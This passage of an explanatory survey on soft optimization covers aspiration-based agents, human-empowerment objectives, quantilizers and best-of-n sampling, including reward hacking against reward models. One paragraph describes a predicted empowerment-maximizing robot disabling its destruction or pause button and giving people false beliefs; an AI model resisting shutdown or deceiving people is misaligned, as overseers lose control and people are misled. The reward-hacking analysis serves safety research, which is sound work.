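*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to several quantities at once, such as the number of apples, the number of oranges and the money spent. The target is then a region that excludes unacceptable combinations. It can also set limits on probabilities, such as at least a 95% chance of bringing home the fruit and at most a 1% chance of breaking something. Such a target includes a safety filter if the world model can predict breakages.

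In this version, the agent first picks any action, by whatever criteria the designer prefers. It then picks other actions that bring the average back toward the target, and takes the first action with the highest probability the target allows. That probability can be low. For the agent that has to buy 2.5 apples on average, staying at home may be the safest action, but if the alternative is walking, it can stay at home only one time in six. The rest of the time, its safety depends on how safe walking is.

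### Criteria that look further ahead

Dima and colleagues list several criteria that take later steps into account. One is the variance of the final total. Another is the divergence from a default policy, which the agent might have learned by watching people do similar tasks. The most unusual is *disordering potential*, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried to, or if it malfunctioned. An agent can compute it backwards from the end of the task:

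H(s) = ln Σₐ exp H(s, a), where H(s, a) is the expected value of −ln Pr(s′ | s, a) + H(s′).

Here s′ is the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s. If the world is deterministic, H(s) is the logarithm of the number of different futures the agent could bring about. A state with 10 possible futures scores 2.3 nats, and one with 1,000 scores 6.9. An agent that avoids high scores will tend not to put itself in a position where a fault could do a lot of damage.

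This counts futures regardless of what they contain, so it has the weakness that Thorstad's Dreamland exposed. A thousand ways to arrange the chairs in a room count for as much as a thousand ways to damage a power grid. A designer would need a world model that describes important differences in detail and leaves out trivial ones.

Disordering potential doesn't break the tie between the apple schedules either. After the first day the agent has 13⁶ possible futures, whatever it did that day. The posts mention another farsighted criterion, the distance between the first and last states of the world, which is also the same for every schedule that ends with fourteen apples. These criteria are meant for side effects, and the example has none. Each new criterion removes only the differences it measures, and the agent has to settle the rest in some other way.

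Dima and colleagues choose among actions with a softmin over a weighted sum of criteria. They also regard randomness itself as a safety measure, since a random action is "very unlikely to be special in a harmful way." That is true only if harmful actions are rare, which the proof doesn't ensure. The target and the farsighted criteria rely on the same world model. If that model omits a side effect, the agent can hit its target, score well on every criterion and still cause harm.

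The guarantee also requires a model simple enough to work through backwards. The project had earlier tried agents that learn by trial and error. *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* reports promising preliminary results from adapting two standard learning algorithms to aim for a set gain.

### When the safety criterion becomes the goal

Heitzig's later work gives a safety criterion a much larger role. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) describe a robot whose only objective is to increase people's ability to reach a wide range of goals, and to do so fairly. By their metric, someone who is certain to reach whichever of eight goals they choose has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. Unlike disordering potential, which measures what the agent could do, this metric measures what people could do with the agent around.

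They tested the idea in a small simulated grid where a locked door separated a person from part of the space. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The robot's choices were soft, with β rising from 1 to 5 during training, so the runs show that an agent can act purposefully without hard selection, but not how much harm the softness would prevent if the metric were wrong.

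Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, explain why β must stay limited. If it is too low, the robot too often takes actions that the metric correctly identifies as disempowering. If it is too high, the robot seeks out actions that only seem empowering because the world model is wrong or the metric misses part of what power means. They think the metric almost certainly misses something.

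The paper's formula makes an action's probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the long-term human power, in bits, that the robot predicts will result from the action. With β = 5, the final value in the grid experiment, an action worth one extra bit is 32 times as likely, and one worth three extra bits is about 33,000 times as likely. Unlike the softmin rule with a fixed odds ratio, this formula doesn't cap how much likelier one action can be than another, so the choice is close to hard selection whenever the robot predicts large differences in power.

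Heitzig and Potham also mention using the metric as a constraint, for instance by forbidding any fall in long-term human power while the robot pursues another goal. The metric would then be a filter again, but they note that there might be no action that satisfies the constraint.

Some of the predicted behavior would worry a designer even if the world model were perfect. The robot would usually let people pause it, but it would probably disable a button that destroyed it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. If it considered its help very valuable, it might disable the pause button too. It might also give people false beliefs about one another when accurate beliefs would make them less able to reach their goals. A lower β would make these choices less frequent, but the metric would still rank them highest.

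## The quantilizer: a random draw from the better part of ordinary behavior

Suppose a thousand people each write a plan for painting one car pink. An agent ranks the plans by how likely they are to succeed, then picks one at random from the best hundred. The agent will usually do better than the average person. It is very unlikely to turn galaxies into pink cars, because almost nobody would propose that, no matter how well it would score.

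Jessica Taylor proposed and named the *quantilizer* in 2015 while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, presents it as a formal version of satisficing. A quantilizer accepts the plans that outscore most ordinary behavior. Its definition also includes a rule for choosing among those plans, which the usual definition of a satisficer lacks.

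The designer supplies a utility function U and a base distribution D, such as the probability that a person would carry out each plan. The agent sorts all plans by U and works down from the top until the plans it has covered have a total base probability of q. It then draws one of them, keeping their relative probabilities:

Q(a) = D(a)/q if plan a is in the top fraction q, and 0 otherwise.

If the cutoff falls partway through a plan's probability, only the part above the cutoff counts. With q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer restricted to plans that someone might carry out.

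Weighting the draw by D deals with the counting problem in uniform draws. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introductory post, worried that a superintelligence could list thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous plan. When D is a distribution of human behavior, all the variations share whatever probability it gives to that kind of plan, so listing more of them doesn't make such a plan more likely to be drawn.

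### How the cap limits harm

Let c(a) ≥ 0 be a cost of plan a that the utility function leaves out. No plan is more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, so

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) c(a) = E_D[c]/q.

The expected hidden harm is therefore at most 10 times that of ordinary behavior when q = 0.1, and at most 100 times when q = 0.01. The designer doesn't need to know what the harm is, as long as it is never negative. Every plan the agent might choose has a density ratio of 1/q, so the KL divergence from ordinary behavior is ln(1/q), or 2.3 nats at q = 0.1.

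In the earlier example, 1,000 plans pass the filter and 10 of them are harmful. If the base distribution is a uniform draw from these plans, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the 100 that score best. Even if all 10 harmful plans are among them, the risk of picking one is 10%. If the harmful plans score 2 points higher on average, about seven or eight of them make the top 100, and the risk is 7.5%.

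| Random draw from | Highest possible risk | Risk if harmful plans score 2 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 plans | 1% | 1% |
| Top 500 | 2% | 2% |
| Top 100 | 10% | 7.5% |
| Top 10 | 100% | 32% |
| Top scorer only | 100% | 67% |

The values in the middle column hold regardless of how the scores relate to harm, but they are uninformative when there are at least as many harmful plans as plans in the draw.

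A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* suggested skipping the very top and drawing from the 85th to the 95th percentile. In the thousand-plan example, this would cut the risk from 7.5% to about 2%, because the harmful plans cluster at the top. The guaranteed upper limit on the risk would stay at 10%, since the band still holds a hundred plans. Someone who replied doubted that a lower band would help much in practice, because it would usually contain bad actions too. Another commenter asked why the agent shouldn't always take the plan at the 95th percentile. That rule would give a single plan a density ratio of 1,000, and that plan could be one of the ten harmful ones.

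A filter uses up part of the safety margin before the selector starts. If half of ordinary behavior passes the filter, restricting the agent to plans that pass already doubles the probability of each. If the agent then quantilizes those plans at q = 0.1, a harmful plan that the filter missed can become up to 20 times as likely as it was in ordinary behavior.

### Why the best rule is a quantilizer

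Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal in two senses. For the first, suppose a designer accepts a selection rule P only if, for every possible non-negative cost function,

E_P[c] ≤ t × E_D[c].

One such cost function is zero for every plan except one, a. For that function, the condition reduces to P(a) ≤ t × D(a). Since a can be any plan, every plan has a maximum probability. To maximize expected utility, the agent should give the best plan its maximum probability, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. This is a quantilizer with q = 1/t.

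The second result concerns the worst case when the designer knows only that the hidden cost averages at most k under ordinary behavior. Take any selection rule S, and let t be its largest density ratio. An adversary could load the entire hidden cost onto the plan with that ratio, which would make the expected cost k × t. A quantilizer with q = 1/t has the same worst case and at least as much utility, so

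max over S of min over c of E_S[U − c] = max over q of (E_Q[U] − k/q).

One commenter on the introductory post thought this theorem was the important part of the proposal, because training methods for language models already keep a model close to a trusted one. But a commenter on *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* pointed out that almost every way of restraining an optimizer is optimal for some worst-case problem. So the theorem is a reason to use quantilizers only where its assumptions about hidden harms hold.

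### When to quantilize, imitate or optimize

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined what happens when those assumptions change. In what Carey calls a *robust reward problem*, true performance is the sum of an explicit reward U, which the agent can see, and an implicit reward I, which it can't:

U*(a) = U(a) + I(a).

The agent also has demonstrations with distribution D. They are *k-adequate* if E_D[I] ≥ −k, which means that the demonstrators lose at most k on average through things the explicit reward leaves out. For example, a teacher may forget to tell the robot not to break vases, but doesn't normally break them. The agent then looks for the rule with the best worst-case performance over all the implicit rewards that fit the demonstrations. The best rule depends on how good or bad the implicit reward can be.

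| Implicit reward | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| At most c | Quantilize, with a suitable q | E_Q[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| At least −c | Optimize or imitate | The higher of max U − c and E_D[U] − k |
| Unlimited in both directions | Imitate | E_D[U] − k |

With c = 0, the first row is Taylor's case, in which the explicit reward can overstate performance but never understate it. With c above 0, the demonstrators may be doing some good that the reward doesn't measure, and a quantilizer may lose it. For example, with q = 0.1, k = 0 and c = 1, nine-tenths of the demonstrated actions could have an implicit reward of 1 and the rest −9, for an average of 0. If the actions with −9 have the highest explicit reward, the quantilizer picks only those.

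If hidden losses are capped at c, an adversary can assign a loss of c to every action a quantilizer might take and offset those losses on average with bonuses on the actions the quantilizer excludes. A maximizer also loses at most c, but it earns more explicit reward. Maximizing is therefore better than imitating ordinary behavior if it gains more than c in explicit reward, and imitating is better otherwise.

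The unlimited case may be the realistic one for an agent that acts widely in the world. Ordinary actions might have enormous unseen effects, some good and some bad, that roughly cancel out. A quantilizer could make the actions with bad effects up to 1/q times as likely while excluding the actions whose good effects offset them. MIRI lists this among the known weaknesses of quantilizers. Imitation avoids this problem because it leaves every action's probability unchanged, but for the same reason it can't improve on the people it imitates.

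### Why a bonus for likely plans isn't enough

A simpler design would add a bonus for likely plans to the utility and take the winner:

a* = argmax [U(a) + λ ln D(a)].

This penalizes bizarre plans, but the agent still always picks one plan, a*, whose density ratio is 1/D(a*). Suppose human operators spread their choices evenly over 1,000 angles for a robot's arm. The agent always picks the same angle, so it is 1,000 times as likely as the operators to choose that angle. If the software recorded angles a thousand times more finely, the ratio would be a million. The bonus would fall by the same amount for every angle, so the agent's choice would not change.

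With a continuous range of actions, each exact action has probability zero, and Carey concludes that the possible loss has no limit. This applies to every algorithm that picks the single action with the best weighted sum of an optimization score and an imitation score. Raising λ, the weight on imitation, doesn't restore the limit on loss, because even an agent that maximizes only likelihood still picks a single action.

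The unlimited loss depends on an adversary who can attach an enormous cost to one exact angle and none to its neighbors. Real costs usually vary more smoothly. If a whole range of angles is equally harmful and operators choose from it one time in 1,000, an agent that always chooses from it multiplies the expected cost by 1,000, however finely the software records angles. That is still far worse than the factor of 10 under a quantilizer with q = 0.1. A fixed choice adds little risk only where ordinary behavior is already concentrated. For example, if half the operators use the same angle, always choosing it doubles its probability.

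A penalty on the whole distribution works differently from a bonus on each plan. An agent that maximizes E_P[U] − λ × KL(P‖D) is maximizing

E_P[U + λ ln D] + λ × H(P),

where H is entropy, a measure of how widely P spreads its probability. The first term is the same mixed objective as before, and the entropy term rewards the agent for staying random. As *GARDO* (2025) notes in an analysis of diffusion models, the best solution gives each output a probability proportional to D(a) × exp(U(a)/λ). Two outputs that were equally likely under D then differ in probability only because of their scores, so the model favors the worse one whenever the proxy wrongly ranks it higher.

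This is soft selection, but a KL limit is looser than a quantilizer's cap because it restricts only the average logarithm of the density ratio. Suppose a harmful plan has a base probability of one in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from the base distribution and picks that plan with a probability of at most one in 100,000. Another rule with the same divergence could pick it about 20% of the time if it left the relative probabilities of all the other plans unchanged. Best-of-n sampling is closer to a quantilizer because it also caps the density ratio. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the density of a draw at score rank u as n × u^(n−1), which never exceeds n.

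### When the base distribution contains disasters

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If one ordinary plan in 1,000 is catastrophic, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has up to a 10% chance of picking a catastrophic plan. A designer could lower the risk by choosing safer demonstrators or filtering their plans first.

The base distribution also determines whether a quantilizer might build a maximizer, as satisficers are free to do. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will tend to avoid this if people would find it bizarre to delegate the task to a maximizer. That seems plausible for painting a car, but many engineers would start on a hard scheduling problem by writing an optimization program. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* acknowledges that quantilizers don't always avoid building maximizers, and tentatively suggests penalizing policies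 that gain much more power than expected.

A learned imitation of people can also include disastrous actions that no person has ever taken. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, considered an ideal Bayesian program that predicts what trusted people would do next, and an agent that seeks reward while staying close to those predictions. In an unfamiliar situation, the program can't rule out an action merely because its data contain no example of anyone taking it.

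The hypothesis that people behave normally until some event that has never happened, and maximize reward from then on, fits every past observation exactly as well as the hypothesis that they always behave normally. The program penalizes it only because it takes longer to describe. If the description takes Δ extra bits, the program gives at least about 2^(−Δ) of its total weight to hypotheses of this kind. An agent could therefore wait for the event and then maximize reward, with a KL divergence of at most about 0.7Δ nats. More demonstrations hardly help, because for a very long time there will still be simple events that have never happened.

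With Δ = 20, maximizing reward every time would require a KL divergence of about 14 nats, so an agent allowed that much could do it. By contrast, if the imitator gave the maximizing behavior a probability of one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would choose it with a probability of at most one in 100,000. But the trusted people would never have done it, so the quantilizer's guarantee is relative to the imitator, not to the people it imitates.

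Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model on a reward while penalizing its distance from a purely predictive model. The predictive model rarely rules out simple behavior, and the trained model exploited this. They describe the results as bad but not catastrophic. They propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, instead of guessing what a person might do. In theory this avoids the problem, but the ideal version takes too much computation to run, and they had no approximation to test.

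### Ten decisions in a row

The factor 1/q applies to one draw. If an agent makes ten independent decisions and quantilizes each at q = 0.5, each decision can double an option's probability, so a particular sequence can become 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely. To limit the factor for the whole sequence to 2, the agent would need q ≈ 0.93 at each step, which means discarding only the worst 7% of options.

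This matters most when harm depends on a combination of decisions. If each independent decision causes its own separate harm, doubling each expected harm only doubles the total. In Taylor's example of combined harm, a trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and ordinary behavior is a coin toss. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. The trades could spell out the code of a dangerous AI even if no single trade were more than twice as likely as usual, though quantilizing each trade for profit wouldn't produce that code.

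Quantilizing the whole plan at once keeps the original guarantee. Suppose an agent picks two numbers between 0 and 1 and wants a high total, and in ordinary behavior every pair is equally likely. With q = 1/8, quantilizing each number separately always gives two numbers above 0.875, and each such pair is 64 times as likely as before. Quantilizing the pair as a whole draws from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5, and each of those pairs is only 8 times as likely as before.

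An agent that has to react to events can't draw a complete list of actions in advance. In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Jeremy Gillen proposes choosing actions one by one from a distribution over whole plans. For the first action this gives

P(a₁) = D(a₁) × Pr(the whole plan ends up in the top fraction q, given a₁) / q,

and later actions follow the same pattern, given the earlier ones. The formula is exact, but the agent has to estimate how often ordinary behavior would lead to a top-ranked plan after each possible action. A commenter doubted that exact versions would often be available, and recalled the standard problem that individually likely actions can add up to a very unlikely policy.

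Another reply applies to Markov decision processes, which are models where the next state depends only on the current state and action. Suppose the hidden cost also depends only on which states the agent visits. The designer can then compare how often a policy π visits each state with how often ordinary behavior does, and choose the policy that maximizes

expected reward − η × max over s of (Z_π(s) / Z_D(s)).

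Here Z is the long-run share of time in each state, with later steps counting for less, and η is the expected hidden cost of ordinary behavior. The density ratio now applies to states instead of sequences of actions, so it doesn't compound over time. If the model is finite and fully known, an algorithm can find such a policy in time that grows polynomially with the model's size. The trading example remains difficult because a state would have to include the whole record of trades, and n trades have 2ⁿ possible records.

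### How small should q be?

The cap limits success as well as harm. If only one ordinary plan in a million would solve a problem, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 solves it at most once in 100,000 attempts. To succeed reliably, it would need q close to one in a million, and hidden harms could then also grow a millionfold. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks that people already do well some of the time. They work poorly when the base distribution is random. Nearly all random motor commands, for example, would leave a robot twitching on the floor, so q would have to be tiny to find anything useful.

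The worst-case formula shows how q should depend on the quality of the score. Suppose utility is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in ordinary behavior, and the hidden cost averages k. The guaranteed value is 1 − q/2 − k/q, which is highest at q = √(2k) when k is at most 0.5. For larger k, imitation (q = 1) is best. With k = 0.02, the best q is 0.2, which guarantees 0.8, compared with 0.48 for imitation. A designer who underestimated k by a factor of 100 would choose a q ten times too small.

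Designers rarely know k. Gillen proposes inferring how hard to optimize from how well a learned estimate of human preferences predicts examples left out of its training. Statistical theory can turn those results into an upper bound on the estimate's average error in ordinary situations. The agent then picks the distribution over plans that has the best worst-case value consistent with that bound. If the bound is on the average distance between estimated and true utility, this distribution is always a quantilizer. With Gillen's preferred measure, based on how much probability the estimate assigns to the true utility, the distribution sometimes also excludes the highest-scoring plans, where the estimates are noisiest.

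This replaces a guess with a measurement, but the measurement has to cover the base distribution's behavior, including its rare disasters. A test set of a few thousand ordinary examples is unlikely to include a one-in-a-million catastrophe, so the designer would have to assume a limit on how much harm such events could do. Gillen also accepts a commenter's practical objection that each small reduction in q makes the agent more useful and only slightly riskier, so its operators will always be tempted to reduce q again.

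### Tests on grids, games and simulated robots

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) tested a simple relative of the quantilizer on a grid of 25 tiles. One faulty tile reported a reward of 1 but was really worth 0, and goal tiles were worth 0.9. The agent explored the grid, chose uniformly at random among the tiles whose reported reward met a fixed threshold, and stayed there. Unlike a quantilizer, it had no base distribution of ordinary behavior.

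With four goal tiles and a threshold of 0.8, the agent's true reward averaged 0.77, compared with 0.01 for a standard learning algorithm and 0.11 for one that used soft selection. With a single goal tile and the same threshold, it averaged only 0.05, although choosing the goal and the faulty tile with equal probability would give 0.45. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 raised the average to 0.38. Results varied widely between runs because an agent that settled on the faulty tile stayed there.

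Soft selection did poorly partly because it randomized over actions instead of the states they lead to. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent with many actions, of which one leads to a good state and all the others lead to a corrupt state with a slightly higher reported reward. A soft choice among the actions nearly always ends in the corrupt state, while a random choice between the two states ends there half the time. Drawing at random from high-reward policies can fail in the same way if most of them get their reward from the same corrupt state. The researchers propose grouping policies by the states that supply their reward, but only as theory, because this requires evaluating every policy.

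Carey used human demonstrations in three simulated tasks. In the first, a car had to get out of a valley but earned explicit reward for being far to the right. In the second, a one-legged robot had to hop forward but earned reward for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game whose score didn't penalize trapping the ball between two bumpers. For each quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrated episodes by explicit reward and trained a neural network to imitate the best ones, with q between 0.5 and 0.01.

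The quantilizers outperformed the maximizers, which exploited the faulty reward in all three tasks. In the hopping task, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than plain imitation, but larger values of q brought little improvement. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball, where the hidden reward could never be positive. Carey notes that the networks learned from a limited sample of demonstrations and only approximated the intended distribution, so they could fall short of the guarantee. A smaller q worsens this problem because it leaves fewer episodes to learn from.

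The same trade-off appears in *Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021). The method learns from a fixed set of recorded actions and imitates only those whose estimated value is above a chosen quantile, which amounts to quantilizing each decision separately. On recordings of a simulated two-legged walker, it scored 83.7, compared with 68.6 for imitating all the data. It also beat plain imitation on a hopper and a running robot. In these tasks the reward was also the measure of success, so the results show that the method is useful but don't test whether it protects against harms that the reward doesn't measure.

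Commenters on *Explained simply quantilizers* describe a direct way to implement a quantilizer with a language model. The designer samples many answers from a trusted model, scores them to estimate the cutoff for the top fraction q, then keeps sampling until an answer exceeds the cutoff. This takes about 1/q samples per answer, or 100 at q = 0.01. One commenter thought such a system would be easy to build but expected it to perform too poorly in practice. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference page last edited in December 2024, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

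## Best-of-n sampling: taking the highest-scored of n answers

If someone asks a language model the same question 16 times, it will usually write 16 different answers. Best-of-n sampling uses this variety by drawing n answers independently from the model, scoring each one, and returning the highest-scored one. The score usually comes from a *reward model*, a second network that developers train on people's comparisons of pairs of answers. The language model supplies the base distribution, and the reward model is the selector.

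### No answer becomes more than n times likelier

Best-of-n is hard selection within a batch, but the batch is random, and that limits what the selector can do. An answer can win only if the model wrote it. If the model writes answer y with probability D(y), the chance that y appears anywhere among n draws is at most n × D(y), so

P(y) ≤ n × D(y).

This holds for any score, even one that an adversary designed. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same ceiling and the same guarantee that the expected hidden harm is at most n times that of the base model. However, a quantilizer with q = 1/16 always returns an answer from the top sixteenth of the model's output, while best-of-16 does so 64% of the time.

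Best-of-n therefore moves less far from the base distribution on average. Its KL divergence is at most

ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 1.84 nats at n = 16 and 4.55 at n = 256, compared with 2.77 and 5.55 for the matching quantilizers. Researchers long treated this formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper limit. If a model has just two possible answers, equally likely, best-of-n can at most return the better one every time, which is a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is accurate when each answer is so unlikely that n draws rarely include the same one twice.

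Beirami and colleagues also show that best-of-n beats a single draw, by the scorer's own measure, at most n/(n + 1) of the time. This limit is 94% at n = 16 and 99.6% at n = 256. Going from 16 to 256 gains less than six percentage points, but it adds 2.7 nats to the average shift and raises the ceiling on how much likelier any answer can become by a factor of 16. A designer who tracks only the average shift could miss a large increase in the probability of a rare harmful answer.

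### What a filter adds

Suppose a filter passes a share s of the model's answers, and a program draws until it has n passing answers, then returns the one with the highest score. The filter makes each passing answer 1/s times as likely, and best-of-n can multiply that by up to n, so an answer can become at most n/s times as likely as under the unfiltered model. If 1 answer in 100 passes and the program takes the best of 16, an answer can become up to 1,600 times as likely. The filter also raises the limit on the KL divergence from the unfiltered model by ln 100, from 1.84 to 6.44 nats.

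The program also has to draw 1,600 answers on average to find 16 that pass. So the ceiling is the expected number of draws, including answers the filter rejects.

Suppose the model writes one kind of harmful answer once in 100,000 attempts, and the filter always misses it but passes only 1% of all answers. A random draw from the passing answers then returns a harmful one 0.1% of the time, and best-of-16 could return one up to 1.6% of the time. The 100-fold increase is unavoidable with this filter, but the further increase of up to 16-fold comes from the selector.

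A strict filter can still make the output safer. If it rejects more than 99% of harmful answers while passing 1% of all answers, a random draw from the passing set is less likely to be harmful than a draw from the unfiltered model. But a filter may pass few answers simply because the task is hard. When 99% of candidate programs fail their tests, most of the rejected ones are probably broken rather than harmful, and harmful programs may make up a larger share of those that pass.

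The program could also draw 16 answers in total. The ceiling would then stay at 16, but 85% of the time no answer would pass, and the program would have to return nothing.

### The winner's curse

When bidders in an auction have to estimate what an item is worth, the highest estimate is usually too high, so the winner tends to overpay. Economists call this the *winner's curse*. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf and colleagues apply the idea to best-of-n, where the answer with the highest score is likely to be one that the reward model overrates.

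How much this matters depends on the errors. Suppose each score is the answer's true value plus an independent error, and both follow a standard normal distribution. The highest-scored of 16 answers then has an average score of 2.5 and an average true value of 1.25. With 256 answers, these averages rise to 4.0 and 2.0. Half of the apparent gain comes from error, but a larger n still produces a better answer on average.

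This changes if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that huge errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. In a large enough batch, the winner will be the answer with the most extreme error. If errors are unrelated to quality, the winner's true value falls back to that of a single draw.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso found in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that when scoring errors are heavy-tailed, penalizing a model for KL divergence during training doesn't stop it from scoring higher without giving better answers. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t², and a model returns an answer with an error above one million 0.36% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. Its KL divergence from the original model is at most 0.1 nats. Errors above one million average two million under this distribution, so the model's average score rises by about 7,200 points.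 Its average true value hardly changes, because almost none of its answers have changed. The model can't do this with normally distributed errors, because extreme errors are so rare that returning them often enough to raise the score this much would exceed the allowed divergence.

Best-of-n is less vulnerable to this trick at moderate n. In the example, an error above one million has a probability of one in a trillion, and best-of-256 can make it at most 256 times more likely. The danger comes from errors common enough to appear among the n answers.

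Such errors can also favor bad answers. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are excellent and score 1, and one in 1,000 has a glitch that makes it score 10 although it is worthless. The rest are worthless and score 0. Best-of-n returns an excellent answer if the batch contains at least one and no glitched answer:

0.999ⁿ − 0.899ⁿ.

The success rate is 10% for a single draw and 80% at n = 16. It peaks at 95% around n = 44, then falls to 77% at n = 256 and 37% at n = 1,000. By n = 4,000 it is 2%, much worse than a single draw. A filter that caught 90% of the glitched answers would only delay the decline, and success would fall to 77% at about n = 2,560 instead of n = 256.

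Gao, Schulman and Hilton made this kind of curve well known with *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgment, trained proxy reward models on its preferences, and compared the two scores as they optimized harder against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell, for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Their models are now old, but researchers still use the design because it lets them measure a true value.

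### How many turning points?

Khalaf and colleagues tried to prove that a single rise and fall is typical. Under their theorem, the average true value can do one of four things as n grows: only rise, only fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

| As the score rises, true value | As n grows, true value | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Monotonic improvement |
| Rises, then falls near the top | Rises, then falls | Reward hacking |
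| Falls, then rises near the top | Falls, then rises | Reward grokking |
| Falls | Falls | Immediate decline |

They state the theorem for any bounded true value, but it needs another condition. Suppose the only good answers are those whose scores lie between the 50th and 60th percentiles or in the top 1%. Best-of-n then returns a good answer 11% of the time at n = 1, 13% at n = 2, 9% at n = 7 and 18% at n = 20, so the rate has two turning points. For best-of-n, the theorem's conclusion holds if true value changes direction at most once as the score rises, as in each row of the table.

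If true value has a single peak as n increases, a designer can raise n until measured true value starts to fall, and stop there. If there could be several peaks, the designer would have to keep testing larger values of n.

### Choosing how hard to select

*HedgeTune*, an algorithm from the same paper, looks for the turning point in data. It starts from a sample of answers with both scores and true values, where the true values might come from a slower, more reliable judge. It converts the scores into percentiles u and solves

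∫ r(u) (1 + n ln u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0,

where r(u) is the average true value at percentile u. In the paper's toy example, true value is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), which peaks at about the 92nd percentile. The solution is n ≈ 12.5. At n = 12 the average true value is 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.19 for a single draw and 0.32 at n = 80.

HedgeTune also works for *soft best-of-n*, which draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(β × score). HedgeTune raises β until answers with higher scores in a typical batch no longer tend to have higher true values.

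A third method, *Best-of-Poisson*, draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and returns the highest-scored of that many answers. This closely approximates the ideal result of training a model with a KL penalty, in which each answer's probability is proportional to D(y) × exp(β × score). Sampling exactly from that ideal would require a sum over every possible continuation of the text. At the same average score, with scores expressed as percentiles, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats higher than the ideal's. The method's ceiling is μ + 1, the average number of answers drawn.

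Khalaf and colleagues tested these methods on 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post. They made the proxy agree with true value except among the highest-scoring summaries, where they reversed it. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen β improved on ordinary best-of-n by about 10% when n was roughly 50 or more.

A more realistic test used 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. The researchers trained small proxy reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labeled by a gold model, sometimes with noise in 25% of the labels. In runs where true value rose and then fell, stopping at the right n avoided the decline, as did soft best-of-n with the right β. Where the proxy disagreed with true value throughout, it was best to ignore the score by setting β = 0.

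The calibration can be wrong if the sample misses rare errors. In the glitch example, a sample of 500 answers has a 61% chance of containing no glitched answer, and the calibration would then favor making n as large as possible. If the program uses a filter, the sample should include only answers that pass it, because the program chooses only among those.

Soft best-of-n offers some protection even without calibration. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, showed that when scores lie between 0 and R, its KL divergence is at most

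ln [ n / (1 + (n − 1) exp(−βR)) ].

The quantity in square brackets is also an upper bound on the density ratio, because it equals n times the highest probability that any candidate can have within its batch. This bound never exceeds exp(βR), however many answers the program draws. With βR = 3, the bound is 9 at n = 16 and 19 at n = 256, and it levels off at about 20. Under ordinary best-of-n, the bound would keep growing with n.

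Aminian and colleagues recommend hard selection when the reward model makes no errors, because this caution is then unnecessary. They tested imperfect scores with a one-billion-parameter language model and prompts designed to expose unsafe behavior, using another language model as the judge of true value. With a weak reward model, quality declined at large n, and soft selection reduced the decline.

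### How accurate the score has to be

The ceiling also limits the effect of scoring errors. If the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base model's ordinary answers is ε, best-of-n can multiply the mean squared error by at most n, so the average error on the answers it returns is at most √n × ε. If ε is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, this limit is 0.04 at n = 16 and 0.16 at n = 256. If a filter passes a fraction s of answers, n/s replaces n, so a filter that passes 1 answer in 100 raises the limit for n = 16 to 0.4.

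A small n has the opposite weakness, since the batch may not contain a good answer. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, combine the two effects. They compare best-of-n with some better policy and measure the model's *coverage* of that policy by C, the policy's average density ratio. A high C means that the model rarely writes the answers the better policy would give. Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of the better policy by at most

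C/n + √n × ε.

The first term shrinks as n grows, and the second increases. The best n is roughly (C/ε)^(2/3). With C = 10 and ε = 0.001, the best n is about 460, and the formula gives a shortfall of about 0.02 from each term. The best possible method would have a shortfall of around √C × ε, or 0.003. Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which best-of-n gets worse as n grows, so the second term reflects a real effect rather than just an overly cautious bound.

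They then designed a method that reaches the best possible rate, called InferenceTimePessimism. It approximates the distribution

P(y) = D(y) × max(0, (score(y) − c)/τ),

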